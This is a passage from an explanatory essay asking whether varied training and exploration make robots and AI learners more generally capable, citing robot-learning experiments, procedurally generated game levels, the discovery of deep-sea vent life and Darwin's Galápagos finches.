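ALAN is good evidence that a robot can find useful practice for itself, but much weaker evidence about general competence, because the kitchens were small and people chose what was in them. Mendonca's later work gave robots more help from people. Another 2023 system learned from videos of people handling things, and then needed less than 30 minutes of practice with a physical robot to learn new skills. In 2024 he and his colleagues had four-legged Spot robots with arms practise tasks such as moving chairs and sweeping. The robots succeeded about 80% of the time on average, but the researchers had chosen the tasks and built in basic knowledge of how to do them.

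### Does variety make a learner more capable?

A robot can learn new facts by exploring a new place, but it gains general ability only if what it learns there helps it elsewhere. There is good evidence that varied training helps robots in unfamiliar rooms. In 2024, Fanqi Lin, Yingdong Hu and colleagues trained robot arms on tasks such as pouring water, then tested them in new rooms with new objects. Performance improved roughly as a power law with the number of training rooms and objects, while extra demonstrations in the same room soon stopped helping.

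Under a power law, each doubling of the number of rooms removes the same fraction of the remaining failures. If that fraction were 40%, a robot trained in 32 rooms would fail about 8% (0.6⁵) as often as one trained in a single room. Reducing failures by the same factor again would take 1,024 rooms. So variety is very valuable at first, and a curious robot might find some of it for itself. But in this experiment people collected the demonstrations with hand-held grippers, so the learner didn't need to explore.

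Physical Intelligence found something similar in 2025 with π0.5, the robot model that later appeared in NVIDIA's tests. The more homes its training included, the better it did in unfamiliar ones. With about 100 training homes, it did roughly as well as a model that had also trained in the test homes. Skills can also transfer between different robot bodies. In 2023 the Open X-Embodiment project combined recordings from 22 kinds of robot. In laboratories with little data of their own, a model trained on the combined set did about 50% better on average than their existing methods.

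Variety can also be simulated. Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI trained agents on video games with program-generated levels. Agents that saw only a few levels tended to memorise them. In some games, agents had to train on as many as 10,000 levels before they did about as well on new levels as on the ones they had trained on. Simulated variety also helped ANYmal, the legged robot that walked up a mountain after training on random virtual terrain.

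All of these experiments tested systems on tasks fairly similar to the training tasks, such as working in other rooms or playing other levels of the same game. They didn't test whether exploring a trench would make a system better at repairing an engine or planning a budget. Remote places also aren't always varied. Much of the deep seafloor is flat mud, and a robot that crossed 100 kilometres of it might encounter less variety than one that visited ten kitchens.

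A defender of exploration could reply that the number of different things a learner encounters matters less than whether any of them contradicts what it believes. In 1971, a standard reference work on deep-sea photographs described the density of life in the deep sea as extremely low. In 1977, an expedition found communities of animals around hydrothermal vents that ultimately depended on chemicals from the vents instead of sunlight. An explorer who found them would learn a fact about biology, and also how badly a confident generalisation from a small sample can fail. That second lesson is useful almost anywhere, and the explorer could learn it without anyone having to design the surprise.

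This is a better argument than the appeal to variety, but the second lesson can also be learned from written accounts. Most biologists have never seen a deep-sea vent, yet they know that life can exist without sunlight. AI systems can learn from what explorers found in much the same way. *BenthicNet* (Lowe, Misiuk et al., 2025), for example, compiles seafloor images from around the world for training neural networks. Existing data can't show a creature nobody has photographed, but later AI systems can all learn from one expedition's photographs of it.

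Darwin relied on someone who had never been to the Galápagos to identify the small birds he collected there. He had mistaken several of them for wrens, blackbirds and other unrelated kinds. In 1837 the ornithologist John Gould examined the skins in London and knew enough about birds to recognise them as a new group of closely related finches. But Darwin had not labelled most of the finches by island, and Gould could not tell from the skins which island each bird came from. Darwin had to use his shipmates' better-labelled specimens to find out where the different kinds lived.
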